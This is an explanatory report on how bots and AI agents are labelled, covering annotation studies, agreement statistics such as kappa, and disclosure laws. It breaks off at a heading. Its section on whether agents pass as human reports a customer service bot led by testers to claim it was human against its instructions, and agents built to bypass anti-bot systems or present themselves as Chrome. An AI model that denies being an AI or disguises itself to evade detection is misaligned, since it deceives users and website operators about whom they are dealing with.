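# Bot labels and AI agents: whether human annotation and agreement between detectors can show which deployed agents are automated

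## What it means to call an account or an agent automated

Bot labelling means deciding which accounts on a social network, or which visits to a website, come from software and which come from people. The labeller starts with a list, such as 10,000 accounts that posted about an election or one day of requests to a web server, and marks each entry "automated" or "human". There is no record of the correct labels to check against. The people who run the accounts usually know the answer, but the labeller usually can't reach them, and those with something to hide would lie.

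The first study devoted to detecting bots on social media dates from January 2010, according to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020). Researchers usually ask people, called annotators, to look at a sample of accounts and label each one bot or human, then measure how far the annotators agree. The researchers treat the labels as correct, call them "ground truth", and use them to train or test a detector, which is software that labels or scores accounts or visits as automated.

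In this report, a bot is an account or program whose actions are carried out wholly or mostly by software, and a social bot is a bot on a social network. Lists of bots have recently begun to include AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as posting or browsing, with limited human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, required a system to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request and to be able to change things outside the chat window. A browsing agent is an AI agent that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. The annotation procedure was developed for much simpler accounts, and it is far from clear that it still works on AI agents.

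### Who wants the label

Researchers want to know which accounts are automated because a study of public opinion goes wrong if it counts a few operators' many accounts as separate people. Cresci cites estimates that bots made up about 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017, 11% of Facebook accounts in 2019, and 71% of the Twitter users who mentioned trending US stocks. Platforms also have a commercial reason. They sell advertising, and marketers cannot tell whether the engagement they pay for is real, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *AB 410* (2025), its analysis of a bill on bots.

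Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, write that bots leave website owners with hosting fees for the extra bandwidth, lost advertising revenue and loss of control over content that ends up in training data. They add that owners now need a finer label than "bot", since a site may want to block crawlers that collect training text but admit an agent acting for a customer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots had passed half of web traffic, more than a year earlier than Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, had predicted in March. In the same article, the security firm HUMAN put one year's growth in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms at 7,851%, though a rise that large mostly reflects how little of this traffic there was before. Both figures are based on visits that a detector labelled automated,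 so they depend on the labelling methods this report examines.

Regulators want people to know when they are dealing with a machine. *Section 17941* of the California Business and Professions Code (2019) forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or sway their vote. Another California law, enacted in September 2026 according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. In Europe, providers have been required since 2 August 2026 to design AI systems to tell users when they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission (2026). The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's guidelines include social network bots among their examples. Until someone can show that an account is automated, none of these rules has much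 force against an operator who does not disclose it.

### What the labeller has to settle first

A label can apply to a post, a session, an account or an operator, and the answer may differ at each level. On the web, a person and an agent may use the same browser minutes apart, so it makes more sense to label the session than the machine. On social networks, Cresci describes botnets, groups of accounts run by one entity, whose members can each look ordinary while the group acts in coordination. A label on the operator would cover all of them. Figures in different units, such as half of web traffic and 15% of Twitter accounts, also cannot be compared.

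Definitions also differ in how much automation they require. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, count any account that is "totally or partially automated" as a social bot. *Section 17940* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) covers only accounts for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". A commentary from ABTL (2019), an association of trial lawyers, noted that neither of the statute's phrases has a settled meaning, so it is unclear whether the definition includes a semi-automated customer service account. A great many accounts meet the researchers' definition but not California's. Researchers call some of these accounts cyborgs, meaning humans assisted by software or software assisted by humans.

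Cresci and colleagues prefer a continuous score to a yes-or-no label. Staufer and colleagues use a rough scale of this kind for agents, with five levels that describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, observer. A product's score does not determine the score for a given session, because the same product can be used at different levels. They place ordinary chat at the first level and "deep research" in the same kind of product anywhere from the third to the fifth.

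The last choice is whether deception belongs in the definition. Cresci describes social bots as automated accounts "mimicking humans", and explains that most research has focused on malicious bots that try to look human because benign bots that don't are easy to find. California's legal definition of a bot does not mention intent. Intent is part of the offence only, and an operator who discloses the bot is not liable. Keeping automation and deception separate is also better for labelling, because if a bot must imitate people by definition, then "bots try to pass as human" is true regardless of the data.

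Three cases give a yes/no label trouble even after the labeller has made all these choices.

A person might write twenty posts on Sunday evening and let an app send them through the week. The account is a bot under the broad research definition, because it is partially automated. It is almost certainly not a bot under the Californian definition, because a person wrote every word. Under the "wholly or mostly" definition, the answer depends on whether the action that counts is writing or sending. Researchers still disagree about such cases. Cresci and colleagues criticise Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, who set out to test a well-known detector, for labelling as human both accounts that cross-post through apps and accounts that post newswire headlines automatically.

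A shop's account might use software to answer routine questions and have an employee answer the hard ones. An annotator who asks a hard question gets a reply from the employee and labels the account "human". Another annotator reads a month of identical answers and labels it "bot". Both observations are correct, but they cover different parts of the account's activity. A label such as "software sent about 70% of the replies" would be useful, but a yes/no form can't record it.

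The most important case for agents is an account that starts with one instruction, such as to post about local birdwatching and build an audience. The agent then picks the topics, writes the posts and publishes them for months. If we count actions, the account is a bot, because software does practically everything. But every post can be traced to a person's request, so a lawyer could argue that all of them are "the result of a person". The bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have addressed this by also covering accounts whose posts are "the result of generative artificial intelligence". It has been held in committee since 29 August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

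### Near-perfect agreement about something else

The reliability and validity of a label are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labelling gives the same answer, and validity is whether the label matches the fact it is meant to record. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable, but its readings are not valid.

*Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (Davoudi, Klein and colleagues, 2019) reports a level of agreement between annotators that few bot studies match. Two professional annotators sorted 10,417 users, drawn from a database of people who had announced a pregnancy on Twitter, into "bot", "non-bot" and "unavailable". Both labelled the same 1,000 users from this set and reached a kappa of 0.93 on them, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

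The annotators were agreeing on whether a user appeared to be posting personal information, and they were instructed to mark the user as "bot" if not. By that test 413 accounts were bots, among them health companies, clubs, forums and support groups where people did the posting. When the team looked at 25 "bot" accounts that its own improved classifier had missed, only one automatically re-posted other users' tweets. Most of the rest had been labeled "bot" because the definition was so broad. Those 25 were the hardest cases, so the share of real automation among all 413 may well be higher, but the study doesn't report that share and the kappa doesn't measure it.

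The label still suits its purpose. The team wanted to find women reporting on their own pregnancies, and a maternity shop's account doesn't help with that, whether a person or software writes its tweets. The label becomes misleading when someone reuses the dataset and takes the column heading "bot" to mean software.

A label can miss the truth in two directions, so measuring its validity takes two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly automated cases that get the label "automated". Specificity is the share of truly human cases that get the label "human". Davoudi and colleagues also ran Botometer, a publicly available detector, on 1,652 of their accounts. The rates they published imply roughly these counts:

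| | Annotators said "bot" | Annotators said "non-bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Botometer said bot | 45 | 127 |
| Botometer said not a bot | 38 | 1,442 |
| Total | 83 | 1,569 |

If the columns showed each account's true status, sensitivity would be 45 out of 83, or 54%, and specificity would be 1,442 out of 1,569, or 92%. Even at that specificity, the 127 false alarms would outnumber the 45 correct hits by more than two to one, because the right-hand column contains far more accounts.

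But the columns don't show which accounts are automated. A shop account that a person runs by hand belongs in the left-hand column, so if Botometer correctly scored it as human, the table counts an error. The 54% measures how well Botometer finds accounts without personal posts, which it was not built to do. Cresci and colleagues warn against testing a detector with a different definition from the one its makers used.

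Labels can come from detectors as well as annotators, but a detector's labels include all of its errors. Some researchers use platform suspensions as labels, although a platform may have suspended an account for reasons other than automation. In self-declaration, the account or agent states what it is. A label by construction is known to be right because the researcher ran the agent or recruited the human. A label from records is based on logs, signatures or ownership data, rather than on how the account looks or behaves.

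### Are agents designed to pass as human?

The claim that developers design AI agents to pass as human conflates three situations. It is the usual reason for doubting that annotators can identify agents, and if it were true of every agent, annotators would have almost no hope of identifying them by looking.

Some developers intend their agents to deceive, or at least to evade bot detection. Staufer and colleagues found that the makers of Browser Use, a browsing agent, advertise that it bypasses anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Fayolle and colleagues describe agents that come with stealth browser settings. A developer may want only to get past a website's filter, though, and not to fool people. An agent can also claim to be human against its instructions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2024 test in which testers easily got a customer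 service bot from the company Bland AI to say it was human, although it was instructed to disclose that it was an AI.

Others look human as a by-product of how they work. A browsing agent drives a full browser, sometimes on the user's own computer, so a website receives much the same traffic as it would from the user. Similarly, a language model writes like people because it learned from their writing, whatever its operator intends. Six of the 30 products in the Index identify themselves much as Chrome does and connect from residential or local addresses. Staufer and colleagues call this mimicking human traffic, which is a fair description of the effect but little evidence of motive. Perplexity, which makes the browsing agent Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so need not follow the rules that sites post for crawlers. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal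 action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

Some agents declare that they are automated. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, printed an email whose opening line identified the sender as an AI agent, "not a person operating one". The email listed the sender's rules, which included never claiming to be human if someone sincerely asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues for training that behaviour into the model, so that a direct question such as "Are you a human?" gets a clear answer wherever the model is deployed. This helps only where somebody can ask, and a web server handing out pages cannot. A declaration is also not proof, since a person can type the same email, and on Moltbook, a site meant only for agents, humans took part without disclosing it.

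The Index has the most useful figures on how many agents fall into each group, as of 31 December 2025. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that it is AI. Seven products publish a stable name and a range of network addresses that a website can check. One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically.

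The annotators worked from public documents and did not test how any agent behaves, so the count of 21 does not show that those agents are hiding. Thirteen of the 30 products are enterprise platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys them. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantive comments. The snapshot also predates the European disclosure rules by seven months. The annotators were consistent, with discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields, but their consistency applies only to the documents, which is a milder form of the problem in the pregnancy study.

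Operators also have a commercial reason not to declare their agents, because declaring an agent reduces its access to websites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent popular websites pairs of requests that differed only in the User-Agent string, the line in which a visiting program gives its name. Requests under the name ChatGPT-User got the same page as a browser on 74% of the top 10,000 sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. The refusal rate was 5.7% for an unknown bot's name and 0.5% for Firefox's.

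Sites mainly refuse agents whose stated names they cannot verify. When Chen and colleagues fetched pages through a vendor's own service, which uses an address that sites can verify, they received 77% of the pages that had been refused to their imitation of the service. A small developer without a recognised address can avoid most refusals by changing one line so that the agent identifies itself as Chrome. The agent then looks human in the server's log, though its developer may never have meant to fool anyone.

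## Having people label accounts

Annotation studies follow much the same steps. A team draws a sample of accounts, writes instructions, and decides what the annotators will see and whether they may answer "undecided". It tests the annotators on accounts whose status it already knows and combines their votes into one label. Each of these choices affects which accounts are labeled bots.

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) used volunteers to label accounts, then used the labels to test and retrain the team's own detector, BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer. *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users* (Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft, 2017) used computer scientists who were also active on Twitter. *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) used paid crowd workers to build a public dataset for comparing detectors. *How Do Social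 Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach on Weibo, a Chinese social network, to build a dataset called MISBOT.

| | Varol and colleagues | Gilani and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts labelled by people | 3,000 | 3,536 | about 11,800 | 100,000 |
| Annotators | 4 volunteers | 4 computer scientists | crowd workers | 315 crowd workers |
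| Opinions per account | at least 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| "Undecided" allowed | yes | no | yes | no |

### Drawing the sample

A random sample is the natural choice because the share of bots in it estimates the share on the platform, but it may contain hardly any bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) describes how researchers studying the Twitter debate about masks checked 500 randomly chosen users by hand. They found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. Researchers can't measure how well a detector finds bots with a sample that contains none.

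Varol and colleagues got round this by using their detector's scores to choose the sample. They scored about 14 million active English-language accounts, divided the range of scores into tenths and drew 300 accounts from each. This gave them plenty of likely bots. But low-scoring accounts are far more common on Twitter than high-scoring ones, so a much smaller share of them was sampled. If a new kind of bot scores low, along with millions of people, the sample may miss it altogether. The raw results also need reweighting before they apply to Twitter as a whole, as the team did when it estimated the detector's overall accuracy, measured against the annotators, at 86%.

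Other samples are skewed in different ways. In the study by Gilani and colleagues, accounts with about 1,000 followers made up 94% of the accounts sorted by popularity but only 37% of those labelled. To build TwiBot-20, Feng and colleagues started from selected accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport and worked outwards along follow links. Varol's team had avoided this method because the result depends on the starting accounts. Bots make up 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20, but this is not an estimate of their share on Twitter. Wan and colleagues began with 100,000 random accounts but dropped more than half as inactive, partly because annotators can't judge an account from a few posts.

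### Writing the instructions

Varol's team gave its annotators examples of bots and humans but no precise instructions, reasoning that no simple set of rules separates the two. This avoids writing a bad rule, but it leaves each annotator to use their own definition of "bot". When two annotators disagree, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the account or about the definition.

Written criteria fix this, but they can also change the question annotators answer, as they did in the pregnancy study. Feng's team gave annotators five signs of a bot: tweets that lack relevance and originality, highly automated activity, links to phishing or advertising, repeated identical tweets, and irrelevant links. Only one of the five is directly about automation. Wan's team had seven signs, and only one, posts flagged as automatic, refers to automation directly. The others include spreading unverified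 negative information, posting illegal content, and being a devoted fan whose posts are more than 80% about one star. According to the guideline, stars buy most of these fan accounts. That may be true of Weibo, but a teenager who posts only about one singer also fits the description.

Feng and colleagues then checked their labels against traits that earlier studies had attributed to bots. The accounts they labeled as bots had somewhat more random-looking screen names than those they labeled as human, which the team took as support for the labels. The bots also tweeted less than the humans, contrary to earlier findings, and the team suggested that bots had evolved to avoid detection. If a mismatch is taken to show that bots have changed, the check can't show that the labels are wrong. Names are a doubtful sign anyway, and Twitter warned readers in *How do you tell if someone on Twitter is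 a person or a robot?* not to assume that an account with a peculiar name is a bot.

### What the annotators see

Varol's volunteers looked at each account's public profile, checking its appearance, what it posted and retweeted, and how it interacted with others. They spent an average of 33 seconds on a human account and 37 on a bot. That is long enough to spot a stock photo or repeated identical posts, but probably too short to judge an account whose posts vary.

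The annotators in Gilani and colleagues' study had a better clue, the name of the app that sent each tweet. They reported that an automated source was a strong sign of automation. This clue relies less on impressions, because an account that tweets only through a scheduling service is using software, whatever its posts look like. It also fits the team's definition, which counts an account as automated if it tweets through a scheduling tool or a program, even if a person wrote every post.

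It is unclear whether researchers can still get the name of the sending app. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter closed its academic interface, which let researchers search the full archive of tweets.

Gilani's team reports 89% average agreement among its annotators. That figure is how often each annotator matched the final majority label, which includes the annotator's own vote. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time, averaged over four popularity groups. They agreed on 96% of the most-followed accounts but only 73% of accounts with around 100,000 followers. Some accounts in that group seemed to have switched from automated to human operation, or the reverse.

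BotOrNot agreed with Gilani's annotators 48% of the time, less than the 56% it would have scored by labelling every account human. Yet a version of the same detector agreed with Varol's annotators 79% of the time. The samples differed, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a bot. Gilani's annotators marked 24 of the 50 most-followed accounts as automated, in a group that included CNN and BBC World. BotOrNot's makers had first trained it on bots caught with honeypots, which are decoy accounts that attract spammers, so it was unlikely to flag a broadcaster.

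### Accounts that annotators can't decide

Varol's team let annotators mark accounts as "undecided" and then removed those accounts. Feng and colleagues list the published dataset at 2,573 accounts, 427 fewer than the original 3,000, though some of the 427 may be missing for other reasons.

Removing doubtful accounts from a dataset makes detectors tested on it look more accurate than they are. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of the 2,573 clear accounts and half of the other 427. Its accuracy on the whole sample is 84%, but anyone who tests it on the published dataset will get 90%. A platform that uses the detector has to classify the doubtful accounts too, and these probably include many that are run partly by software.

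Forcing annotators to choose a label can also produce errors. Wan and colleagues tell annotators who are unsure that the first impression is the most important. If annotators share a stereotype of what a bot looks like, they will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote won't remove them. Gilani's annotators also had to choose "human" or "agent", and the team then discarded accounts on which they split two against two, which also removed doubtful accounts, but after labelling.

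### Test questions with known answers

Some crowd workers label accounts without looking at them, and low pay can encourage this. Wan's team paid about $28 to have 1,020 accounts labeled, or less than three cents each. At the pace of Varol's volunteers, that work would take about ten hours.

Studies usually check annotators by mixing in accounts that are plainly bots or plainly human. Feng's team kept only the annotators who got more than 80% of these right. Wan's team required the same score on 20 hidden test accounts, and 300 of its 315 annotators passed, with an average score of 93.75%. Someone guessing at random has well under a 1% chance of passing, so such a test weeds out people who aren't trying.

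The team chose test accounts that were, in the guideline's words, "easy to judge", so the test can't show that the annotators are accurate on harder ones. On the ordinary accounts, the 300 annotators' Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, averaged only 0.43. If they had been right about 94% of those accounts too, and had made their mistakes independently, kappa would have been about 0.75, assuming that 37% of the accounts were bots, as in the final labels for active accounts. Under the same assumptions, annotators with 83% accuracy would produce a kappa of roughly 0.43. If the annotators tended to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be lower still.

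A harder test needs difficult accounts whose status someone knows for certain, such as bots that the researcher runs. Annotation can't establish that status, because the test is meant to measure how well annotators judge difficult accounts.

### Counting the votes

With a fixed budget, researchers can have many accounts labelled once each or fewer accounts labelled several times. Varol's team required only a 10% overlap between annotators, so most accounts may have only one person's label. Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time (kappa 0.41). They agreed with the detector slightly more often, 79% of the time (kappa 0.5).

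Varol and colleagues took these figures as grounds for high confidence in both the annotation and the detector, which seems too generous. If all the mistakes were independent and equally common on bots and humans, the two percentages would fit annotators who are right about 85% of the time and a detector that is right about 91% of the time. The detector would then be more accurate than the people whose labels are supposed to test it. But the annotators and the detector relied on the same profiles and tweets, so they may have shared many of their mistakes, and we can't tell from the percentages whether they did.

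Extra votes help when annotators are usually right. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. An odd number of annotators also avoids ties.

Feng's team went further and accepted the crowd's verdict only when four of five annotators agreed. They sent the remaining accounts direct messages with simple questions and judged the replies. Team members then examined the accounts that were still unresolved and discarded those they could not agree on. They said the crowd's answers were "not reliable" without these steps. The messages are the best part of the procedure because they provide new evidence, which another round of votes on the same profile would not.

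The team's rule for verified accounts is weaker. It treated every account verified by Twitter as human, so a verified news account that posts its headlines automatically is labelled human in TwiBot-20 but would probably be labelled automated in Gilani's data.

Annotators' mistakes also spread to models trained on their labels. Wan's team took the majority of three votes, trained models on the result and used them to label another 411,635 active accounts. If the annotators mistook devoted fans for bots, the models learned to do the same.

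### Can people recognise bots at all?

None of these studies could measure how often the annotators were right, because the annotators' labels were the only ground truth. In *Experimental Evaluation*, Kolomeets, Tushkanova and colleagues (2024) identified bots independently of the annotators. They set up fake groups on the Russian social network VKontakte, bought "likes" from three traders and noted which accounts delivered them. Sixty-two students who had attended lectures on bot detection then labelled a mixture of bought and ordinary accounts. The team removed the "I do not know" answers, which cut the total from 2,877 to 2,434, so the results cover only cases where the students felt able to decide.

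| Quality sold | What the buyer gets | Share that students labelled "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | software-created account, almost empty profile | 84% |
| Mid | account created by software or a person, full profile | 79% |
| High | a real user's account, stolen or bought | 41% |
| Live | a person, presumably, who is paid per task | 56% |

Kolomeets and colleagues conclude that people can't detect sophisticated bots in most situations, and that researchers should stop using human labels to train detectors. For the high-quality accounts, a majority vote would be less accurate than a single annotator. If each annotator is right 41% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 33% of the time.

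But the team counted any account that someone can hire for manipulation as a bot, including accounts that people operate. A student who called a "live" account human was therefore counted as wrong, even though the account was very likely not automated. The students did well on the low-quality accounts, the only group that was certainly made by software. So the experiment shows that annotators often miss accounts for hire, but it is much weaker evidence that they miss well-made software.

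The results for ordinary accounts may matter more. The student annotators labeled as human 93% of accounts that belonged to known university students, but only 39% of accounts drawn at random from the whole network. Some of the random accounts may have been bots, and many had empty profiles. Even so, specificity depends on which humans are in the sample, and a team that samples humans from one active community will overestimate how well its annotators do elsewhere.

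### Calling opponents bots

Politics can also affect the label. Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree?*, showed 151 people 24 mock Twitter profiles and asked whether each was a human or a social bot. The profiles were made to look human, bot-like or ambiguous, and their politics either matched or opposed the participant's. The team had predicted that people would take political opponents for bots. Wischnewski's doctoral thesis, *Misinformation on social media* (2022), explains that there was no such bias in the sample as a whole. It appeared only among younger participants who had come across social bots before and spent more time on social media.

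An effect found in a subgroup after the main prediction has failed is weak evidence, but this subgroup looks a lot like the people researchers recruit as annotators. Gilani's and Feng's teams both wanted active Twitter users.

Wischnewski's thesis also describes a follow-up in which 223 American users did see profiles from their own side as more human, and it cites a similar finding by Yan and colleagues from 2020. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of American voters, also found that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots. The bias is probably real, but its size among annotators who follow written guidelines is still unknown.

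Outside research, the use of the word "bot" has changed. Assenmacher and colleagues collected 22 million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 containing "bot", and used a language model to pick out about nine million in which one user accused another of being a bot. Until 2016, the words used most like "bot" in these accusations included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, they were words like "troll", "idiot" and "moron". Of the twenty largest topics that drew accusations in 2021, thirteen were political. In a sample of pairs of American accusers and accused, most accusations went from left-leaning to right-leaning accounts, although that alone doesn't show who was wrong.

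The team also looked up Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher scores, with a correlation of 0.23. Afterwards the correlation was close to zero, at 0.08. Botometer scores are not ground truth, and the comparison leaves out accounts that Twitter had already deleted. But the change in vocabulary doesn't depend on Botometer, and it is enough to rule out using accusations as labels. It is also a reason to define "bot" for annotators, since a volunteer told only to "mark the bots" in 2021 may have understood the request quite differently from one in 2015.

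### If the sample may contain AI agents

These teams developed their procedures for simpler accounts, and a team that expects AI agents should change nearly every step. An agent that writes varied posts may score low on a detector trained on older bots, so sampling by that detector's score could group it with the humans. Dividing the sample by account age or posting volume would be safer.

The instructions should no longer list repetition, irrelevant links and unoriginal posts as signs of a bot, because a language model can easily avoid all three. Instead of choosing "bot" or "human", annotators could answer separate questions about who seems to choose the topics, write the text and send the posts, and whether the account claims to be a person. Annotators will often be unable to answer, so the team should publish the unanswered questions along with the individual votes. It should also report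 a detector's results on doubtful accounts separately.

Annotators also need more than half a minute per account and more than the profile page. Months of posts with exact times would help, as would the name of the app that sent them, if the platform provides it. A human-sounding reply to a direct message is now weak evidence that a person runs the account, because an agent can answer a simple question just as fluently. Messaging is still useful because some agents will say they are automated when asked. Each political account should go to annotators from both sides, so that the team can check whether the labels depend on the annotators' politics.

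The most important change is to the test questions. The team should run some agents itself, recruit some people, and hide easy and hard cases of both among the accounts to be labelled. It can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each kind of account. If annotators recognise fewer than half of the agents of some kind, more votes won't make the label reliable, and the team needs records instead. The team will need to replace the test accounts as models improve.

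Twenty planted agents are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the final label is right for 16 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it is right for 160 out of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%.

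## What agreement between annotators does and does not show

Most bot studies report how often their annotators agree but not how often they are right, and agreement can be a very poor guide to accuracy. In a 2017 experiment on Twitter accounts, a crowd recognised 91% of one kind of bot, although the annotators' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was near zero. The crowd recognised only 24% of another kind, with a higher kappa.

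### How kappa corrects for chance

Two annotators who label at random will still agree on many accounts. If each calls 30% of accounts bots without looking, both will say "bot" 9% of the time and both will say "human" 49% of the time, so they agree on 58%. Kappa measures how far annotators get beyond that level, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

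Varol and colleagues reported 75% agreement between annotators and a kappa of 0.41. They did not report chance agreement, but these figures imply that it was about 58%, from (0.75 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41). Agreement therefore exceeded chance by 17 percentage points, out of a possible 42. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think about disagreement. Varol's annotators disagreed on 25% of accounts, about 0.6 times the 42% expected by chance.

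This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each of them says "bot". Crowdsourced studies usually need Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two votes per account and lets different people label different accounts. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains the calculation. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an account, averaged over all accounts. With three votes, that share is 100% if the vote is unanimous and one third if it splits two to one. Chance agreement is the square of the share of all votes that are for "bot" plus the square of the share that are for "human".

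Suppose three people label each of 100 accounts. They agree unanimously on 60 (20 bots and 40 humans) and split two to one on the other 40 (20 in favour of "bot" and 20 in favour of "human"). In each split, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so observed agreement is 60% plus a third of 40%, or 73%. Of the 300 votes, 120 are for "bot", so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.44.

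Kappa can be low because one annotator applies a label more often than the others, even if no one is confused. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. One calls 60% abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for all five and 0.75 without that one. An annotator with a broader idea of what counts as a bot could lower kappa in the same way.

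### The same annotators can get a different kappa

Kappa also depends on the mix of accounts. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no" and agreed on 53, or 88%. Both said "yes" to 52 eyes and "no" to one, and kappa was 0.18. If the 53 agreements had been 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa would have been 0.77.

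This matters for bots because they are rare in some samples and common in others. Suppose annotators are right about 90% of bots and 90% of humans, and their mistakes are independent:

| Share of bots in the sample | How often two annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 82% | 0 |

The annotators are equally good in every row. Varol's volunteers labeled a sample that deliberately included many likely bots, and their kappa would probably have been lower on a random sample of Twitter users. Ranking studies by kappa therefore makes little sense unless their samples are similar.

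### A crowd tested on accounts with known labels

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues asked a crowd to classify 4,428 Twitter accounts that the team had already labelled. The genuine accounts belonged to users who had answered a question from the team. The "traditional spambots" repeatedly posted job offers. The "social spambots" came from three groups, which promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, a mobile app called Talnts, and products on Amazon.

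The Rome accounts had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers. They posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and videos. But all of them retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes.

The team recruited Twitter users through a crowdsourcing site and paid them 10 cents for every five accounts. It kept only those who got more than 70% of the test questions right, which left 247 trusted contributors from 42 countries. The test accounts were easy ones, including traditional spambots but no social spambots. Each of the 4,428 accounts received three votes, and the majority decided. During the experiment 142 accounts became unavailable, leaving these results:

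| | Accounts | Majority was right | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 91% | 0.007 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 92% | 0.410 |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 24% | 0.186 |

The majority label was correct for 94% of the accounts labelled "spambot" and 51% of those labelled "genuine". These shares would be different on Twitter as a whole, since two thirds of the accounts in the experiment were bots.

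The crowd identified 51% of the Amazon bots but only 8% of the Rome bots, and the published figures imply about 17% for the Talnts group. It also labeled 8% of the genuine accounts as spambots, so its labels could not distinguish the Rome bots from real people.

The labels for the social spambots came from the researchers' own inspection, not from the operators' records. The 24% is therefore how often the crowd agreed with the researchers, who had studied the accounts more closely. The researchers were probably right about most of the Rome group, since it would take a lot of people to retweet every post by hand within minutes.

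### Why kappa was near zero when the crowd was right

Cresci and colleagues calculated kappa separately for each kind of account, so all 1,516 accounts behind the kappa of 0.007 for traditional spambots were bots, as in the last row of the table of made-up samples. They were therefore wrong to take that figure to mean that contributors "rarely agreed on the class" of these accounts.

Suppose each vote on these accounts has an 82% chance of being right, independently of the others. Two contributors will both be right 67% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time, so they agree on about 70% of accounts. But since 82% of votes are for "spambot", the formula for chance agreement also gives 70%, and kappa is zero. Kappa would also be zero if the contributors were right 60% or 99% of the time. When each vote has an 82% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 91% of the time, which matches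 the experiment. Vanbelle and colleagues also warn that kappa can be close to zero despite 85% agreement when the cases are much alike.

Within a single class, kappa measures whether some accounts are consistently harder to classify than others. *Inter-rater agreement and reliability*, a study of a checklist for medical research, expresses this kind of kappa as the variance between the items divided by the total variance. The job-offer bots were all about equally easy to recognise, so there was almost no variance between them. The kappa of 0.410 for genuine accounts means that contributors tended to mistake the same real people for bots.

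This affects how much is gained from extra votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading signals from language models, uses a standard model in which the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item. Applied to the 2017 results, the model gives these estimates:

| | One vote is right | Majority of three is right | Two contributors agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 82% | 91% | 71% |
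| Genuine accounts | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Social spambots | 28% | 24% | 67% |

Voting raised accuracy by about nine points on the traditional spambots but by only two on the genuine accounts, where annotators kept mistaking the same people for bots.

Cresci and colleagues also concluded from the kappas that people were "more in agreement on this mistake" (the social spambots) than on the traditional spambots they got right. The estimates suggest that contributors agreed slightly less often on the social spambots. The exact percentages depend on the model. Without it, the published figures are consistent with anything from about 60% to 72% agreement for either group, so they don't support the team's conclusion. The higher kappa shows that some social spambots were much harder to recognise than others. Differences between the Rome, Talnts and Amazon groups would be enough to produce a kappa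 of roughly 0.09, about half the reported value.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

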